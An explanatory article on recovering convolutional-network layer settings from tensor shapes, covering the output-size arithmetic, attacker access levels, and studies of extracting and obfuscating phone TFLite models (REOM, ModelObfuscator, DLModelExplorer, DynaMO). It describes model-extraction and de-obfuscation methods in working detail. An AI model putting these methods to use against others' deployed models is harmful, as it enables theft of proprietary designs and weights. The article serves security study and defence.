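# Recovering convolution-layer hyperparameters from tensor shapes: attacks on neural-network architectures and defences against them

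## Convolution layers, their hidden settings and why attackers want them

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies or transforms images, sound and similar data. It passes the data through a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Phones, medical scanners and cars run such networks on their own chips. The companies that train them often want to keep the design private, so they strip out layer names, encrypt files, or keep the network on a server and let customers send it inputs. The sizes of the arrays are harder to hide, because the hardware has to reserve memory for the arrays, move them and take time to process them. Security researchers have studied how much of a hidden design an outsider can rebuild from those sizes, or from signals that partly reveal them. They call copying a network's design, weights or behaviour without permission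 model extraction, and they call the network under attack the victim model.

### A convolution layer on a 5 × 5 grid

A convolution layer's input feature map might be a black-and-white image five pixels high and five wide, a grid of 25 brightness values. A filter is a smaller grid of weights, say 3 × 3. The layer lays the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine weights by the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the products as one output value. Then it moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats this, row after row. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the output feature map is a 3 × 3 grid. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, stress that each output value depends on only a few inputs, and that the same weights are used at every position.

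Kernel size is the height and width of the filter. Padding is a border of zeros around the image. With one ring of zeros, a 5 × 5 image becomes 7 × 7, and a 3 × 3 filter fits in five positions each way, so the output is as large as the original image. Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. With a stride of two, the padded image gives a 3 × 3 output and the unpadded one gives a 2 × 2 output. Dilation is the spacing between the filter's weights. With a dilation of two, the nine weights fall on every other pixel and span a 5 × 5 area, which fits on the unpadded image in only one position, so the output is a single number.

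Two examples so far have produced a 3 × 3 output, one with no padding and a stride of one, and the other with padding and a stride of two, so the sizes alone do not always determine the settings.

Designers use a much narrower range of settings than the definitions allow. According to the chapter *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, convolutional networks almost always use odd kernel sizes such as 1, 3, 5 or 7, because an odd filter has a centre pixel, so equal padding on both sides can keep the height and width unchanged. A 3 × 3 filter with padding of one and a stride of two is a very common way to halve a feature map's height and width, and the ResNet family of image classifiers uses it throughout. Some layers depart from these settings, such as one with a 16 × 16 filter and a stride of 16, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of separate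 patches. Padding can also differ between layers with the same filter and stride, depending on how the developer specified it. For a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of two and an input of even size, Keras's "same" option adds a row of zeros at the bottom and a column at the right, but none at the top or left.

Real inputs also have depth. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a filter needs a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each, or 27 weights in all. The layer adds the three results together, so one filter still produces one flat grid. To produce more grids, the designer adds filters, each with its own weights, and the layer stacks their outputs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* explains that each output channel has its own filter, which takes in all the input channels. Ten filters on the padded colour image would use 270 weights and give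 a 5 × 5 output with ten channels. The filter count is the only setting that appears directly in the output shape of an ordinary convolution. Kernel size, stride, padding and dilation jointly affect only the height and width.

Other layers sit between the convolutions. A pooling layer slides a window over the feature map, as a convolution does, but takes the largest or average value in the window and has no weights. An activation function changes each value by a fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and does not change the shape. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the number of outputs does not depend on the input size. Engineers call any of these steps in a deployed model an operator.

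### Depthwise and transposed convolution

A depthwise convolution processes each channel separately. R Documentation's *layer_depthwise_conv_2d* lists three steps: split the input into channels, convolve each channel with its own filter, and join the results along the channel axis. On the colour image, this takes three flat 3 × 3 filters, or 27 weights, and gives three output channels. An ordinary convolution would need 81 weights for the same output shape, which is why designers of networks for phones like depthwise convolutions. The designer can also apply several filters to each channel, a setting called the depth multiplier in Keras' *DepthwiseConv2D*. With a multiplier of two, 12 input channels produce 24 output channels.

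A transposed convolution usually makes a feature map larger. The layer multiplies the whole filter by each input value and places the resulting patches in a larger output grid, summing values where patches overlap. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Transposed Convolution*, a 2 × 2 input and a 2 × 2 filter give a 3 × 3 output. With a stride of two, the patches land two positions apart and the output grows to 4 × 4. Padding removes rows and columns from the output instead of adding them to the input, so padding of one would cut the 3 × 3 output to a single value. Designers use these layers when a network has shrunk an image and must return it to full size, as in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

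Some papers call this operation deconvolution. Dumoulin and Visin advise against the word because a true deconvolution would undo a convolution and return the original values, whereas a transposed convolution restores only the original height and width. When the stride is above one, it may not restore even those, because an ordinary convolution can map several input sizes to the same output size. Most frameworks therefore offer an extra setting, output padding, to select the intended size.

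### Architecture and weights, shape and element count

A network's architecture consists of the types, order, connections and settings of its layers. A designer normally fixes the architecture before training, which then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the filters. Two companies can train the same architecture on different photographs and get networks that do quite different jobs. Training has its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, but the attacks on convolution layers aim to recover the layer hyperparameters: filter count, kernel size, stride, padding and dilation.

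A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes. TensorFlow's *Introduction to Tensors* defines a tensor's shape as the length of each axis and its size as the total number of items, which is the product of those lengths. "Element count" is a clearer name for the total, because "size" can also mean the shape. A feature map of height 13, width 13 and 256 channels holds 43,264 values, as do maps of 26 × 26 with 64 channels and 52 × 52 with 16. The shape therefore determines the element count, but the same element count can fit many shapes, several of which may look ordinary in a convolutional network.

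An observer who measures data in bytes has to know the number format to work out how many values there are, because a value may take up four bytes, two or one. A list of a tensor's dimensions also does not always show which one is the height, because some software stores the channels first and some stores them last.

### What a stolen architecture is good for

The usual motive given for stealing a model is money. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes a trained model as intellectual property that took data collection, careful design and long tuning to produce, and points out that a thief gets its function without paying for that work. It cites an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. That figure is a poor guide to the value of a convolutional network's layout, because it is the cost of training very large language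 models, and training produces the weights, not the layout. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, adds that closed models are usually modified versions of common architectures. The valuable secret may therefore be a handful of changes to a published design, though these can still take a team months of experiments to find.

The stronger motive for stealing the architecture is that an attacker needs it to recover the weights, which is why Horváth and colleagues call it the first secret that an attacker wants. A measurement of a chip multiplying numbers is hard to interpret without knowing which layer the chip is computing and how many weights that layer has. Every method of weight recovery in their survey either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it. Seven of the studies in their table make that assumption,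 so they depend on someone else having recovered the architecture.

Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker fool the model. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer, and they are easier to find on a copy that the attacker can inspect freely. The attacker can build a copy with the same architecture, but still has to train it or fill in its weights, and a change that fools the copy may not fool the original. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on the user's own device. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs altered to fool the model, and about a quarter with theft of intellectual property. Half of the defences addressed theft, and none addressed altered inputs.

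### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker who controls the device that runs the model can learn the most. The owner of a phone can search an app's files, read its memory and add monitoring code to the running program, which is called instrumentation. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, developers accept this exposure for privacy, speed and bandwidth, and because rules in health care and finance limit what data may leave the device. The attacker can usually obtain full shapes, with height, width and channels separate, because the software must give each operator the dimensions of the arrays it works on. This is true even if the developer has removed the layer names and settings from a model that the attacker has unpacked. A compiled program may keep the dimensions only as loop limits and buffer sizes, which are harder to interpret. Some developers run the model inside a trusted execution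 environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the system cannot read. This makes the attack harder, although their review notes many published ways around such isolation.

An attacker who can see only memory traffic learns less. Many networks run on an accelerator, a chip specialised for this arithmetic, which keeps feature maps and weights in separate memory and fetches them as needed. The attacker watches which addresses the chip reads and writes, and in what order. Encrypting the data hides the values but does not, by itself, hide the addresses. From the addresses, the attacker can work out how much data each tensor holds and, if the number format is known, how many elements it has. This count does not determine the tensor's shape, since the three feature maps of 43,264 values would occupy the same amount of memory. The count is also correct only if the chip moves every value.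 If an accelerator compresses its data or skips zeros, the amount of traffic no longer matches the size of the tensor.

Attackers who take physical measurements or share hardware with the target can record a duration, a power reading, a radio emission or the state of a cache (the small, fast memory inside a processor). None of these directly gives shapes or counts, so the attacker has to infer the layers. Some attacks require being close to the device, as in Horváth and colleagues' example of a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Others work at a distance. Mohammadi and colleagues describe cloud servers on which strangers' programs take turns on one processor, so that one customer's software can detect delays caused by another's. Both surveys reasonably count memory access patterns as side channels too, but an address trace indicates a tensor's size much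 more directly than a power curve does.

The physical attacks rest on demanding assumptions. In the general threat model that Horváth and colleagues draw from the literature, the attacker can get close to the chip, record and analyse its power use or emissions, and practise on a second, identical device, while the victim's device has no countermeasures. Many of the studies on architectures also assume that the attacker knows the input.

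An attacker limited to queries has the same access as an ordinary customer, who sends inputs to a service and reads the answers. The attacker may learn what size of image the service accepts and how many values it returns, but does not see the shapes or element counts of the layers inside, and must infer everything about them from how the answers change with the inputs. This is the weakest position for an attacker and the easiest to obtain, since it needs no access to the hardware or software.

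### How the studies differ

Some of the evidence is arithmetic and proof. One can derive a layer's possible settings from its input and output shapes. The result holds for every layer that fits the definition, but it does not show whether an attacker could obtain those shapes.

Researchers test an attack by running it on a network whose settings they know but hide from the attack, then counting the correct answers. The results depend heavily on which network they choose and what they count as an answer. Horváth and colleagues separate attacks that recover components, such as layer types and kernel sizes, from attacks that rank a list of known architectures by how well each fits the measurements. Five of the studies in their table do the latter. Ranking is useful to an attacker who wants to know which standard design, such as ResNet, a product uses, but it cannot identify a design that is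 not in the list.

In experiments on simulated hardware, a program calculates what the chip would do. Researchers can vary one feature at a time and record every memory access without error. But the simulation has only the noise that researchers put into it, so it usually gives the attacker a clearer view than a probe or a rival program would get from a real chip.

Measuring real chips is the hardest test of an attack, but its results apply most narrowly. Mohammadi and colleagues list several things that disturb real recordings, including compilers that rearrange the work, arithmetic in mixed number formats and hardware scheduling. An attack that works despite these disturbances shows that the leak exists on that board, but it may need rebuilding for another, since platforms differ in how they process a network and how they leak. Horváth and colleagues simulated the recovery of weights and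 also checked the practical limits of published attacks on a commercial Xilinx accelerator.

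## What input, output and weight shapes determine, and what they leave open

An observer has the best chance of recovering a hidden network's layer settings when they know the shapes of every layer's input feature map, output feature map and weight array. Someone who controls the device can often obtain all three. The observer can read some settings directly from the weight shape. The rest must satisfy one equation for the height and another for the width, and each equation may have one sensible solution or several.

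### The weight shape

The weights of a convolution layer form a four-dimensional array, and the order of the dimensions depends on the software library. PyTorch's *Conv2d* puts the number of filters first, then the number of channels each filter takes in, then the kernel's height and width. TensorFlow's *tf.nn.conv2d* puts the kernel's height and width first, then the number of input channels, then the number of filters. A layer with 96 filters, each 11 × 11 over three colour channels, therefore has weights of shape 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 in PyTorch and 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 in TensorFlow.

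TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices, puts the filter count first. In a test case from Google's code, weights of shape 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 turn three-channel images into feature maps with 16 channels. The other three dimensions are all 3, so the shape would be the same whatever their order.

An observer who does not know the library can usually work out the order of the weight dimensions by comparing them with the feature maps. In the 96-filter layer, only one dimension matches the 96 output channels and only one matches the three input channels, so the remaining two, both 11, are the kernel's height and width. The comparison fails when sizes coincide, as they do in Google's test case. The order of the feature-map dimensions can also vary, since TensorFlow puts the channels last by default but can put them first.

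The weight shape also shows whether the layer splits its channels into groups. PyTorch's documentation describes a layer with two groups as working like two convolutions side by side, each taking half the input channels and producing half the output channels. If the input has 64 channels and the weights have shape 128 × 32 × 3 × 3, each filter takes only 32 of the 64 channels, so there must be two groups.

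Knowing the kernel size settles some cases that the feature maps alone leave open. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of an 8 × 8 input that becomes a 4 × 4 output. A plain 5 × 5 filter does this, and so does a 3 × 3 filter with a dilation of two. The observer can tell them apart because the first has 25 weights per channel and the second has nine.

### The output-size formula

Height and width do not affect each other, so the arithmetic can take one axis at a time. Dumoulin and Visin derive the output size by counting the positions where the filter fits. With no padding and a stride of one, there are input − kernel + 1 of them. Padding lengthens the input at both ends, a larger stride divides the number of steps and drops any remainder, and dilation widens the filter's span to dilation × (kernel − 1) + 1. Putting these together gives

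output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel − 1) − 1) / stride⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and padding is the number of zeros on each side. PyTorch's documentation has this formula, and Dangel (2023), in *Convolutions and More as Einsum*, a paper on faster ways of computing with convolutions, uses an equivalent one with the terms in a different order.

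The observer knows the input, output and kernel sizes, so the height gives one equation with three unknowns, which are stride, padding and dilation. The width gives a second equation, but it adds nothing if the feature maps and filters are square, and its settings may differ from those for the height. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a filter three high and five wide turns a 50 × 100 feature map into a 26 × 100 one. The height has a stride of 2, padding of 4 and dilation of 3, while the width has a stride of 1, padding of 2 and dilation of 1. An observer who assumed a dilation of 1 could explain the output height with a stride of 2 and padding of 2, and the shapes would not reveal the mistake.

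Whenever the kernel size is odd, extra padding can offset extra dilation and leave the output size unchanged. Raising the dilation by one lengthens the filter's span by the kernel size minus one, and adding half that amount of padding to each side compensates exactly. A filter three pixels high therefore needs one more unit of padding on each side for each extra unit of dilation. In the PyTorch example, dilations of 1, 2 and 3 fit the height with paddings of 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

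An observer can resolve the ambiguity by assuming a dilation of one, but this assumption rests on designers' habits and cannot be deduced from the shapes. It is safe for most image classifiers but riskier for networks that label every pixel, because, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, dilation lets such a network take in a wide area without shrinking its feature maps. Dilation has no effect on a 1 × 1 filter, which has no gaps between weights to widen.

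### Why rounding down hides some settings

A filter that moves several pixels at a time may not reach the far edge. Dumoulin and Visin show this with a 3 × 3 filter, padding of one and a stride of two. Inputs five and six pixels wide both give an output three wide, and on the six-pixel input the filter never reaches the last column of padding. With a stride of four, four consecutive input sizes share each output size.

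The same leftover space can also hide the amount of padding. One more ring of zeros makes the input two pixels longer, and if the filter still cannot take another step, the output stays the same size. Once the observer has determined the stride and dilation, the number of possible padding values depends on the stride. A stride of one or two allows only one value, because two extra pixels always make room for at least one more step. A stride of three allows one or two values, and a stride of four allows two (unless one of them would be negative). Since most layers have a stride of one or two, this ambiguity mainly affects the few layers that shrink their input faster, often the first layer of a network.

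With a kernel size of 11 and a stride of four, an input 227 pixels wide gives an output 55 wide whether the padding is zero or one, so the shapes don't determine which was used. Without padding, the filter can travel 227 − 11 = 216 pixels, which is exactly 54 steps of four, and the starting position makes 55. With one pixel of padding on each side, it can travel 218 pixels, or 54.5 steps, which rounds down to 54, so the output is again 55 wide. Padding of two is ruled out because the filter could then travel 220 pixels, or 55 steps, and the output would be 56 wide.

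These two layers compute different outputs. Without padding, the 55 windows cover the image from the first pixel to the last. With padding of one, every window starts one pixel earlier, so the first includes a column of zeros and none reaches the image's last column. A copy with the wrong padding would have the right shapes throughout, but would compute each of this layer's values from a slightly shifted patch of the image.

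The stride is much more certain. A stride of three would give at least 73 outputs, more than the actual 55. A stride of five would give 44 without padding, and reaching 55 would take at least 27 zeros on each side, more than twice the width of the filter. That much padding is implausible because many of the filter's positions would cover only zeros. Dilation is harder to rule out by arithmetic alone, because a dilation of two fits with a stride of four and padding of five or six.

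Some software allows different amounts of padding on each side, which leaves more possibilities open. TensorFlow, for instance, accepts explicit amounts for top, bottom, left and right. Only the sum of the left and right padding affects the output width. In the 227-pixel example, with a dilation of one, totals of zero, one, two and three all give an output 55 wide. These totals can be divided between left and right in ten ways, whereas equal padding allows only two.

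### "Same" and "valid" padding

Many models do not store a padding amount at all, only a word. In TensorFlow, "valid" means no padding, and the output size follows from the formula above with padding set to zero. "Same" means enough padding to give

output = ⌈input / stride⌉

where the half-brackets now mean rounding up. The library adds the smallest total that produces this size. If the total is an odd number, the extra row or column goes at the bottom or right, so a total of five becomes two rows above and three below. TensorFlow's documentation contrasts this with PyTorch and Caffe, an older library, in which the developer gives a number and both sides get the same amount. PyTorch now accepts the word "same" as well, but only for a stride of one.

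Phone models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format, now called LiteRT, follow the TensorFlow rule. Google's *LiteRT operator versions* lists what a depthwise layer stores: a padding type, two strides, a channel multiplier, an activation function and two dilation factors. The layer doesn't store the padding amount, which Google's code calculates from the stride, dilation, input size, filter size and output size. *mltk.core.TflitePadding*, part of the chip maker Silicon Labs' toolkit for these models, also offers the two padding types and reports the padding's width and height as calculated values. An observer who knows the padding type and the other settings can therefore calculate the padding and doesn't need to recover it separately.

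This resolves the 227-pixel example. "Same" padding would require 227 divided by the stride, rounded up, to equal 55. A stride of four gives 57 and a stride of five gives 46, so no stride works and the padding must be "valid". Without padding to offset a wider span, only a stride of four and a dilation of one fit an 11-pixel filter. The same three widths therefore leave several candidates in one library but only one in another, so knowing which software produced the model helps an observer considerably.

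"Same" padding, though, hides the dilation and sometimes the stride. The output size depends only on the input size and the stride, so a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of one keeps a 14 × 14 feature map at 14 × 14 whether its weights are adjacent or three pixels apart. The stride is still clear on large feature maps, since only a stride of two reduces a width of 224 to 112. It may be ambiguous on small ones, since strides of four, five and six all reduce a width of seven to two.

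Confusing "same" padding with "valid" padding can be harmless. "Same" adds as little padding as possible, so it adds none when the unpadded output already has the right size. If both modes fit the observed shapes with the same stride and dilation, they therefore describe the same computation. One example is the 16 × 16 filter that cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches with a stride of 16.

The shapes leave the stride ambiguous when "valid" and "same" padding both fit, but with different strides. For example, a three-pixel filter reduces a width of five to three under "valid" padding with a stride of one and under "same" padding with a stride of two. Without dilation, these two settings give the same output width only if the input feature map is one or two pixels narrower than twice the filter's width. For a 3 × 3 filter, that means a map four or five pixels wide, a size that occurs only near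 the end of most image networks.

Developers who want some other amount of padding in Keras put a separate zero-padding layer before a "valid" convolution, according to Dive into Deep Learning. The padding layer has its own input and output shapes, and the difference between them gives the total padding. If the image is 227 pixels wide before the layer and 229 after it, the layer added two columns, but the shapes do not show how many went on each side.

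The shapes also leave open what fills the padding. PyTorch can fill the border with zeros, mirror the image, repeat its edge values or wrap around to the opposite side, and the shapes are the same in each case. The choice does change the output values. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a 3 × 3 filter of ones passes over an image of ones with a border of zeros, producing nines in the interior, sixes along the edges and fours in the corners. A mirrored border would give nines everywhere. Classifiers usually pad with zeros, while networks that generate or restore images often use one of the alternatives, because the darker edge that zeros produce would be visible in the picture.

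### A one-pixel output

When the output is a single pixel, the stride can't be determined from the shapes because the filter has only one position. For example, an unpadded 7 × 7 filter on a 7 × 7 feature map gives a 1 × 1 output whether the stride is one, two or fifty.

When a filter fits at only one position on its input, the stride affects neither the shape nor the values of the output, so a copy with the wrong stride behaves identically as long as the images stay the same size. The difference appears with larger images, if the network accepts them. On a 9 × 9 feature map, the same filter produces a 3 × 3 output with a stride of one and a 2 × 2 output with a stride of two.

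A one-pixel output sometimes rules out a stride of one. If the input feature map is eight pixels wide and the filter seven, with no padding, a stride of one would give an output two pixels wide. The stride must therefore be two or more, but the shapes don't determine its exact value.

### Telling depthwise layers from ordinary ones

PyTorch treats a depthwise layer as a grouped convolution in which each input channel is its own group. Dividing the number of output channels by the number of input channels gives the channel multiplier (called the depth multiplier in Keras), so a layer with 32 input channels and 64 output channels has a multiplier of two.

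In PyTorch's layout, the weight shape alone usually identifies the layer type. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution from 32 channels to 64 has a weight shape of 64 × 32 × 3 × 3, or 18,432 weights. The depthwise version has a shape of 64 × 1 × 3 × 3, or 576 weights. The 1 as the second dimension means that each filter uses a single input channel.

TensorFlow stores depthwise weights in the order height, width, input channels, multiplier, so the weight shape alone does not always identify the layer type. An array of shape 3 × 3 × 32 × 1 could belong to a depthwise layer with a multiplier of one or to an ordinary layer with one filter. The output shape distinguishes them, because the depthwise layer produces 32 channels and the ordinary layer produces one. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) use size rules of this kind in DLModelExplorer, a tool that identifies layers in phone models after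 a developer has scrambled the layer names.

If the input has only one channel, the two layer types perform the same computation. An observer cannot tell them apart from the shapes, but one who chose the wrong type would still build a working copy.

Depthwise layers use the same height and width formulas as ordinary convolution, so everything above about stride, padding and dilation applies to them too.

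### Transposed convolution and the missing pixel

The output size of a transposed convolution follows from the spacing of its patches, the span of the last one and the padding trimmed from both ends. PyTorch's *ConvTranspose2d* gives it as

output = (input − 1) × stride − 2 × padding + dilation × (kernel − 1) + output padding + 1

An ordinary convolution with a kernel size of three, a stride of two and no padding reduces input widths of both five and six to two. A transposed convolution meant to reverse that step receives a feature map two pixels wide, which could have come from either width. Its output is five pixels wide if the output padding is zero and six if it is one.

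Dumoulin and Visin define this extra setting, output padding, as the remainder that the original convolution dropped, so it ranges from zero to one less than the stride. Keras' *Conv2DTranspose layer* enforces the upper limit and calculates the output shape if the developer leaves the setting empty. In an example from PyTorch, a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter, a stride of two and padding of one reduces a 12 × 12 feature map to 6 × 6. The matching transposed layer returns 11 × 11 by default, but if the developer requests 12 × 12, the library adds output padding to produce that size.

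An observer has an easier problem than the designer because both the input and output sizes are already known. If a layer with a three-pixel filter and a dilation of one turns an input of size 6 into an output of size 12, its stride must be two and its padding and output padding must both be one, as long as the padding is smaller than the filter. With a stride of two, output padding can only be zero or one, and whether the output size is odd or even determines which.

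With larger strides, the shapes can again fit more than one padding setting. Adding one unit of padding removes two pixels from the output width, and two units of output padding restore them. A four-pixel filter with a stride of four turns a width of 14 into 56 when padding and output padding are both zero, and also when padding is one and output padding is two. As in the 227-pixel example, the two outputs are the same size, but their values are shifted by one pixel relative to each other.

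It may also be unclear whether a layer is transposed. An output several times larger than the input is a strong sign that it is, since an ordinary convolution would need an implausible amount of padding to produce it. The weight shape can also help, because PyTorch stores a transposed layer's input channels before its output channels, the reverse of an ordinary layer. A 3 × 3 layer from 64 channels to 32 therefore has weights of shape 64 × 32 × 3 × 3 if it is transposed and 32 × 64 × 3 × 3 if it is not.

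Tensor shapes do not distinguish a transposed convolution from an ordinary one when the stride is one and the input and output channel counts are equal. Dumoulin and Visin show that a transposed convolution with a stride of one is equivalent to an ordinary convolution, usually with different padding. For a 3 × 3 filter with padding of one, the padding is also the same. An observer who mistook the transposed layer for an ordinary one would have to rearrange its weights before the copy gave correct outputs.

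### What each layer type gives away

Pooling layers have no weights, so weight shapes cannot reveal their window size. Dumoulin and Visin calculate their output size with the convolution formula, without padding or dilation. If a pooling layer shrinks the 55-pixel feature map from the earlier example to 27, a stride of two fits with a window of either two or three. The shapes also do not reveal whether the layer takes the maximum or the average of each window.

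All of this requires the full shapes, because element counts alone leave far more candidates. The table below assumes that the observer knows these shapes and the library's weight layout, and that the output is more than one pixel high and wide.

| Layer type | Fixed by shapes | Narrowed by shapes | Invisible in shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | Filter count, kernel size, input channels, number of groups | Stride, total padding, dilation | Which sides get the padding and what values fill it; dilation under "same" padding |
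| Depthwise convolution | Kernel size, input channels, channel multiplier | Stride, total padding, dilation | As for ordinary convolution |
| Transposed convolution | Filter count, kernel size, input channels, number of groups | Stride, padding, output padding, dilation | Whether the layer is transposed, if the stride is one and the channel counts are equal |
| Pooling | Number of channels | Window size, stride | Whether it takes the largest value or the average |
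| Fully connected | Number of inputs and outputs | Nothing further to find | Any activation function built into the layer (also true of the convolutions above) |

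## Tests on phone models with hidden layer names and settings

Anyone who installs an app can look through its files, and if the app contains a neural network, those files may list the settings of every layer. Most published tests use models in Google's TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) format. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to disguise TFLite models and have shown that an attacker can defeat some of them by observing the model as it runs.

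### How exposed ordinary app models were

An ordinary TFLite file names each layer's type and lists its weights, stride, padding type and dilation. It does not list a convolution's kernel size separately, so a program that rebuilds the layer has to get it from the shape of the weight array. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a tool that does this when it turns an app's model back into source code.

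TFLite can run a model but cannot calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the answer. The most effective methods of fooling a network need gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this limitation protects models, using REOM, a tool that converts a TFLite model into an equivalent PyTorch model, which does support gradients. They downloaded 173,905 recent apps from Google Play, found TFLite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. REOM converted 226 of the models (92.6%), while existing conversion tools could handle only 16.

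The existing tools mostly failed for simple reasons. For example, phone models often store numbers as 8-bit integers to save space, and PyTorch cannot calculate gradients for those. REOM turns the integers back into ordinary weights and rewrites phone-only operators as combinations of basic ones. It was less successful with 24 models containing operators that the developers had written themselves or that newer software no longer supported. For these, it searched for a standard operator with a similar name and checked whether the two gave similar outputs. This worked for six models, and the other 18 were REOM's only failures.

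On nine image classifiers, the converted models' accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.36 percentage points. Earlier attacks used a similar model, found or trained elsewhere, to work out how to fool the one in the app, and succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks using REOM's copies succeeded 89.03% of the time, with image changes a hundred times smaller.

The 92.6% is the rate of successful conversion between formats. It does not measure how well an attacker can recover hidden settings, because these models' settings were not hidden. It also excludes the 430 apps that contained TFLite code but yielded no model, some of which may have encrypted their models or downloaded them after installation.

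### ModelObfuscator's five measures

In *ModelObfuscator*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model file useless to such tools. Their program alters both the file and the copy of the TFLite library that the developer ships with the app. The altered library runs the altered file and gives exactly the same answers, but standard software cannot interpret the file.

The simplest of its five measures is renaming, which gives each layer its own random name, such as "Tozwyu" for a convolution. The original files of the ten test models used 50 type names for 510 layers, and the disguised files used 510, so a reader can no longer tell which layers are of the same type.

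Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the file and into the library's compiled code. The team did this partly because an attacker can guess a layer's type from the shape of its weights. The disguised file also replaces readable settings, such as the stride, with a string of numbers.

Neural structure obfuscation writes false output shapes into the file. The developer can choose random shapes or give every layer the largest output shape in the network. In the published example, every tensor appears to be a 224 × 224 image with three channels. An observer who put those figures into the output-size formula would wrongly conclude that no layer shrinks its input. The library ignores the false entries and uses the real shapes when it runs the model.

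The other two measures change the apparent connections between layers. Shortcut injection adds false links between non-adjacent layers, and extra layer injection adds dummy layers. The library ignores both when it calculates the model's result, although a dummy layer still creates an output and takes up memory.

The team tested the five measures on ten models, two from Android apps (one for recognising fruit and one for diagnosing skin cancer) and eight from Google's public collection. Three conversion programs could each read nine or ten of the unprotected models, and a program that parses the file directly could read all ten. None of the four could read any disguised model. Any one of the measures alone stopped all four programs, so this was not a demanding test.

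Smart App Attack, a method that searches for a public model with a similar structure and weights, was harder to stop. It found a match for eight of the ten unprotected models. Renaming, false shapes, shortcuts and dummy layers each left that number at eight when used alone. Parameter encapsulation alone cut it to two, and all five measures together cut it to zero.

Adding shortcuts and dummy layers also made the networks less similar to their originals. On a scale where identical networks score 1, adding 30 of each lowered the average similarity to 0.67, about the same as some pairs of different models in the test. MiDaS, a large network that estimates distances in photographs, scored 0.92 because adding the same number changes a long network less.

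The disguise added about 1% to the running time and 20% to memory use. It also made the apps 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes larger, mainly because the library needs separate code for each renamed layer.

The team expected that an attacker would have to reverse-engineer the compiled library by hand, which would take considerable effort. A year later, their follow-up study described an automated method that avoids most of that work.

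### How DLModelExplorer recovered the hidden information

A disguised layer must still receive the correct weights and produce the correct output whenever the model runs. In the DynaMO paper, Zhou and colleagues exploited this with DLModelExplorer, a tool that runs the model on made-up inputs and uses instrumentation to record the data each layer receives.

The test covered renaming, parameter encapsulation and dummy layers. It left out false output shapes, which the researchers considered too weak to include because the real shapes exist while the model is running and an official TFLite function reports them. It also left out false shortcuts, because an attacker can remove each link in turn and see whether the model still works.

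DLModelExplorer records the weights as the library loads them, along with settings such as the stride and padding. To find dummy layers, it replaces one layer at a time with a step that passes its input through unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer was a dummy. These steps don't recover the layers' real names.

It uses shapes for this last step. For a layer with weights, it compares the input, output and weight shapes with the rules for three layer types: ordinary convolution, depthwise convolution and fully connected. The number of output channels distinguishes the two kinds of convolution when their weight arrays have the same shape.

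The paper includes the output-size formula among these rules, but the tool does not have to solve it for the stride or padding because it has already read both from memory. Where the shapes fit two padding values, as in the earlier 227-pixel example, DLModelExplorer would read which one the layer used. Its success is therefore good evidence that someone who controls the device can get past these disguises, but it shows little about how much an attacker could recover from shapes alone.

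Shapes are less useful for identifying layers that have no weights. An activation function and an addition can both leave the shape unchanged, so the tool compares values instead. It runs known operators with guessed settings on the recorded input and looks for one that produces the recorded output. Comparing values should also distinguish max pooling from average pooling, which comparing shapes cannot do.

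The team tested DLModelExplorer on the ten models from the ModelObfuscator study. It correctly extracted 98.76% of the weight arrays, where a correct array had every value within 0.0001 of the original. It identified 98.39% of the layer names correctly, with a low of 91.18% on one model, and distinguished genuine layers from dummies with 99.89% accuracy. Each model took 5 to 20 minutes.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for stride, padding or dilation, and the team didn't report checking them. The paper says that the tool extracts a layer's settings in much the same way as its weights, so the settings were probably about as accurate as the weights. The evidence for filter count and kernel size is better, because both follow from the shape of a correctly extracted weight array.

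No tool that identifies disguised phone layers appears to have a published test on transposed convolution, either. DLModelExplorer's three stated rules do not cover it. A transposed layer that doubles the height and width of its input would fit none of them, and the paper does not say what the tool does in that case. The results therefore apply mainly to classifiers and similar networks, and less to networks that output a full-size image.

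### DynaMO's reply

The same paper proposes a defence, DynaMO, that alters the weights of the layers themselves. If it did this by multiplying one layer's weights by a secret number and dividing the layer's output by that number before the next layer, an attacker could find the extra division step in the program and reverse it.

DynaMO puts the correction into the weights of another layer instead. For example, it can halve one layer's weights, which halves that layer's outputs, and double a later layer's weights to restore the correct values. An attacker who records the data between the two layers gets the wrong values, and neither layer contains an unusual step. DynaMO chooses the pairs of layers and the secret scaling factors at random, and can include the same layer in several pairs.

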